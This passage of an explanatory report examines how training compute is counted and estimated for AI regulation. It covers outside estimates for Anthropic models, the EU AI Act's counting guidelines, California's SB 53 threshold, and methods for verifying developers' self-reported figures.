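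Kaplan and McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or say how they counted. The word "most" also allows exceptions, which people quickly overlooked. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) summarized the statement as a claim that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commentator who often estimates the compute of AI models, replied that the claim was about most Claude models released in 2026. That claim is consistent with larger totals for Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class.

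According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Many outside estimates cover only pretraining, so they can't be compared with it directly. If post-training was substantial, the pretraining runs must have used well below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the outside estimates were further off than they look.

Some proposals for international agreements depend on these estimates. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public on the grounds that authorities would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP.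 Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a benchmark curve fitted to models trained with the older methods would overestimate the new model's compute about threefold.

### One commentator's estimate, before and after

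Nesov also revised an earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.x, a series of large Anthropic models. The numbers are one forum commentator's guesses, but Nesov explained enough of the reasoning to show how a single disclosed limit changes an estimate.

The original guess was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens then gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had assumed Anthropic trained in FP8, partly because NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while older chips are only twice as fast.

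The size came partly from the cost of serving the model. A company's prices and profit margin suggest what it pays to produce each token. That cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls as the company makes fuller use of its chips. Nesov had assumed that serving achieved 60% to 70% of what the chips could do. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a model half as large, but the margins would then fit only if utilization was about 30%. Nesov settled on a compromise with four changes:

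- about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion
- 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120
- about 40% utilization in serving instead of 60% to 70%
- training in BF16 instead of FP8

The new total is 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the old one. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. The smaller model size halves it again, because at a fixed ratio a model with fewer parameters also gets fewer tokens, so compute falls with the square of the size. Nesov's estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because BF16 is slower.

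Serving costs are too similar under the old and new guesses to distinguish between them. Cost per token is roughly proportional to parameters divided by utilization, which is 1,000 for the old guess (650 ÷ 0.65) and 1,125 for the new one (450 ÷ 0.4). The inputs are too rough for that difference to be meaningful.

If the limit of 10²⁶ applies to Opus 4.x, which Nesov thinks likely for versions 4.5 to 4.8, it rules out the original combination. But it doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Changing either the size or the number of tokens would have been enough, as the last two rows of this table show:

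| Case | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's original guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Nesov's revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Same size, fewer tokens | 650 billion | 39 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Same ratio, smaller model | 370 billion | 120 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |

The limit doesn't directly test the number format or the serving utilization, and it can't confirm the revised total, since 2 × 10²⁵ would also satisfy it. But it could rule out the revised total if it includes post-training. A pretraining run of 7.3 × 10²⁵ would then leave at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ for everything afterwards, or 37% of the pretraining compute. That would have been plenty by 2024 standards, but it may not be enough for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

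It is also unclear what Anthropic counts as one model's training. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that both Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting afresh. Opus 4.8 may also have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. Its compute total could include only the latest stage of training, all stages, or conceivably some of the compute for Mythos 5. Without a counting rule, outsiders can't be sure that their estimate and Anthropic's limit refer to the same quantity.

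Nesov also applied the same fourfold correction to a future model that the disclosure did not cover. The forecast for Anthropic's next very large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, fell from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in BF16.

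## What developers are asked to count and report

A developer knows its model's size, the number of training tokens and how long its chips ran, so it doesn't have to guess these figures as outsiders do. It still has to decide which operations to include in the training compute total. The EU has fairly detailed guidance on this, while California's law covers it in two sentences.

### The EU's rule

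Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

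The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count because they update the parameters. Generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) also counts, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that merges several models, or starts from existing parameters, must include the compute that trained those parameters.

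The European Commission lets developers leave out:

- generating public synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- experiments whose only product was what the staff learned, including failed attempts to generate synthetic data
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
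- training the parent model in distillation
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory

Developers may count operations from the model's design, estimate them from the chips used and how long they ran, or use another method, as long as they judge the total accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever the number format, as the Frontier Model Forum's brief also recommends.

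A developer using the hardware method needs to measure its chips' utilization to be sure of staying within the 30% margin. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30% utilization, which is also plausible, the total would be 40% lower. The developer may subtract the repeated calculations, which keep the chips busy but don't have to be counted.

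The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission published them on July 18, 2025, though Mayer Brown (2026) gives the year as 2026, probably by mistake. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on August 2. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

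Little of this information becomes public. Developers describe their computing resources in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The main document they must publish is a summary of the training content.

### California's rule and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". This total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

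Post-training therefore counts in California, although Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining. The definition doesn't specify what makes a modification material, or whether the total includes compute used for synthetic data, auxiliary models, distillation or abandoned runs. It also gives no calculation method or margin of error. Two developers could follow the law in good faith and get different totals for the same model.

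The rules are a little clearer for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. That seems to exclude a company that makes small changes to a very large model. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

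SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer has to know whether the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations but doesn't have to publish the figure.

An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110 from October 2023, used the same figure, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the order's second threshold, which covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough networking. A cluster with exactly that speed would need about 12 days at full utilization to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

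### Where the counting rules disagree

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a more systematic proposal by outside experts. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, suggest asking two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

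If either answer is yes, the computation counts.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows why the second question matters. The program learned Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search through possible continuations and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on the result. Counting only the parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because it generated positions suited to the program's own level of play at the time, which would be much less useful for training a different program.

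Reinforcement learning for language models often has the same structure. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer uses the grades to update the model. Writing an answer takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and by this logic those operations count even if the developer never trains on the answer. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens covers only the tokens used in training, so it could badly undercount the compute for this stage.

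The proposal and the Commission's guidelines differ on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, just as nobody counts the effort of writing human text. They also point out that it's hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, let alone which model produced it. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's rule fits that wording better, and developers can at least track the data they generate themselves.

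The compute used by auxiliary models is harder to attribute. Erben and colleagues use the example of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI trained partly on preferences between pairs of answers. Several models wrote answers, and another model graded them. A fixed copy of Tülu then calculated how likely it would have been to write each answer. Erben and colleagues count only that last calculation and the training itself, because the answers and grades could be reused elsewhere. Together these took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model. Omitting them would barely change the total, even though they raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

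Neither set of rules counts the parent model's training compute toward a distilled model's total. If Claude Opus 4.8 did learn from the outputs of Mythos 5, its EU total would include the compute for generating those outputs (assuming they weren't public) but not the compute for training Mythos 5. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, since a distilled model clearly gets some of its capabilities from its parent. In practice, though, it is difficult to decide how much of the parent's training to attribute to each model that learns from it, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to do so.

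The largest numerical disagreement is over combined models. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component's 10²⁵ FLOP, because a combined model's capabilities aren't the sum of its components' capabilities.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California's SB 53 |
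|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Counts | Excluded | Not stated |
| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |

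Erben and colleagues write that their technical advice generally agrees with the Frontier Model Forum's brief, though the two differ on matters such as fixed reporting deadlines. A useful test from Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is whether a rule discourages developers from managing risks. The EU's exemption for evaluations and red-teaming passes this test, because counting that compute would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less. Exempting safety training as well would be riskier, and Erben and colleagues advise against it because such training often improves capabilities too.

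### One model under different rules

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, all active for every token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

The developer also used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data, which is enough for another model of the same size to generate about 10 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of those tokens, 1 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens would be synthetic, but the Commission would still count the compute used to generate all 10 trillion. Reinforcement learning took another 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute used to generate the model's answers.

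| What counts | Total | Relative to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, if the synthetic data is reusable, as Erben and colleagues propose | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Exactly equal |
| All three, under the Commission's guidelines | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The Act's presumption applies only to *more* than 10²⁵ FLOP, so only the Commission's count triggers it. The model is far below California's threshold under any of these rules.

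Measurement error matters about as much as the choice of rule. If the pretraining figure is off by up to 30%, the true value lies between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, so it could be on either side of the threshold even before anyone counts the other stages. The Commission's total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could also be on either side, since its range starts at 8.4 × 10²⁴. With a 30% margin, only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ or above about 1.43 × 10²⁵ shows which side a model is on. A developer whose estimate falls between those figures would probably do best to notify the Commission, which lets developers argue at the same time that their model isn't among the most capable.

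Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the error by calculating the total from both the model's design and the hardware, then taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission didn't adopt this idea. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gave a figure 1.4 times as high for this model's pretraining, the mean would be 1.06 × 10²⁵, and pretraining alone would exceed the threshold. Averaging reduces the error if the two methods' errors are independent and similar in size, but increases it if one method is accurate and the other isn't.

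They also propose that developers needn't track minor techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. That saves work for models far from the threshold. For this model, reinforcement learning is 10% of their total, so under their rule the developer would have little detail on a stage that decides whether the count reaches the threshold.

### Checking a reported figure

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that compute governance in the EU, the US and the UK relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

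Cloud companies' records are the most readily available evidence. These companies already track how many chips a customer uses, of which type and for how long, for billing and other business purposes. An inspector could use these records to estimate an upper bound on the customer's training compute. Ansari rates this method as deployable now, but one company's records don't cover chips at another company or in a developer's own data center. Erben and colleagues say it's unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain cloud data.

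An outside auditor could compare the developer's operation count with its hardware logs. Existing technology is enough for this, but the auditor would need access to confidential records and someone who can separate the final training run from experiments. It would be normal for the two methods to differ by a factor of 1.4, so an audit is better at catching large errors than at deciding whether a training run near the threshold crosses it.

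Erben and colleagues also recommend investigating models that score unusually well for their reported compute. However, better training methods would also produce such scores, so a high score could justify asking questions but wouldn't be evidence of a false report.

Counters built into the chips are the least ready. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an uncooperative developer. Tamper-resistant metering still needs research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years to deploy it widely. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work to displace existing chips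 in frontier AI development. Even a perfect counter would give only the number of operations, so someone would still have to decide which of them to attribute to the model.

### Where the line belongs

In the EU, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current threshold would cover many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks and would strain the regulator's capacity. They think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies.

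The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technological developments require it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, by April, the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, when Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the rules in force.

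Anthropic, by contrast, has argued for a lower threshold. Since June 2026 it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10²⁵ FLOP, which Erben and colleagues consider too low for the EU. Anthropic's own models illustrate the case for a lower threshold. Going by its December disclosure, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 aren't frontier models under SB 53, even though some advanced the frontier.

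Better training methods will widen this gap. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, which is tenfold in about 15 months. If that estimate is right, by the end of 2026 a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ when SB 53 became law.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. It has to consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed.

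Worries about the exact number are usually answered with Heim and Koessler's argument that a threshold is only a first filter. Ansari similarly considers training compute useful for initial screening but insufficient by itself, partly because models can gain capability from extra compute after release, which the thresholds ignore. The argument is stronger in the EU than in California. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, and a developer above the line can contest its classification. SB 53's definition has no such exceptions, so a model below 10²⁶ FLOP isn't a frontier model however capable it is. Setting the threshold too high is therefore a bigger problem in California, which is a good reason to lower it there even if the EU raises its own. Limiting the change to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare small companies,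 which may soon be able to afford 10²⁵ FLOP.
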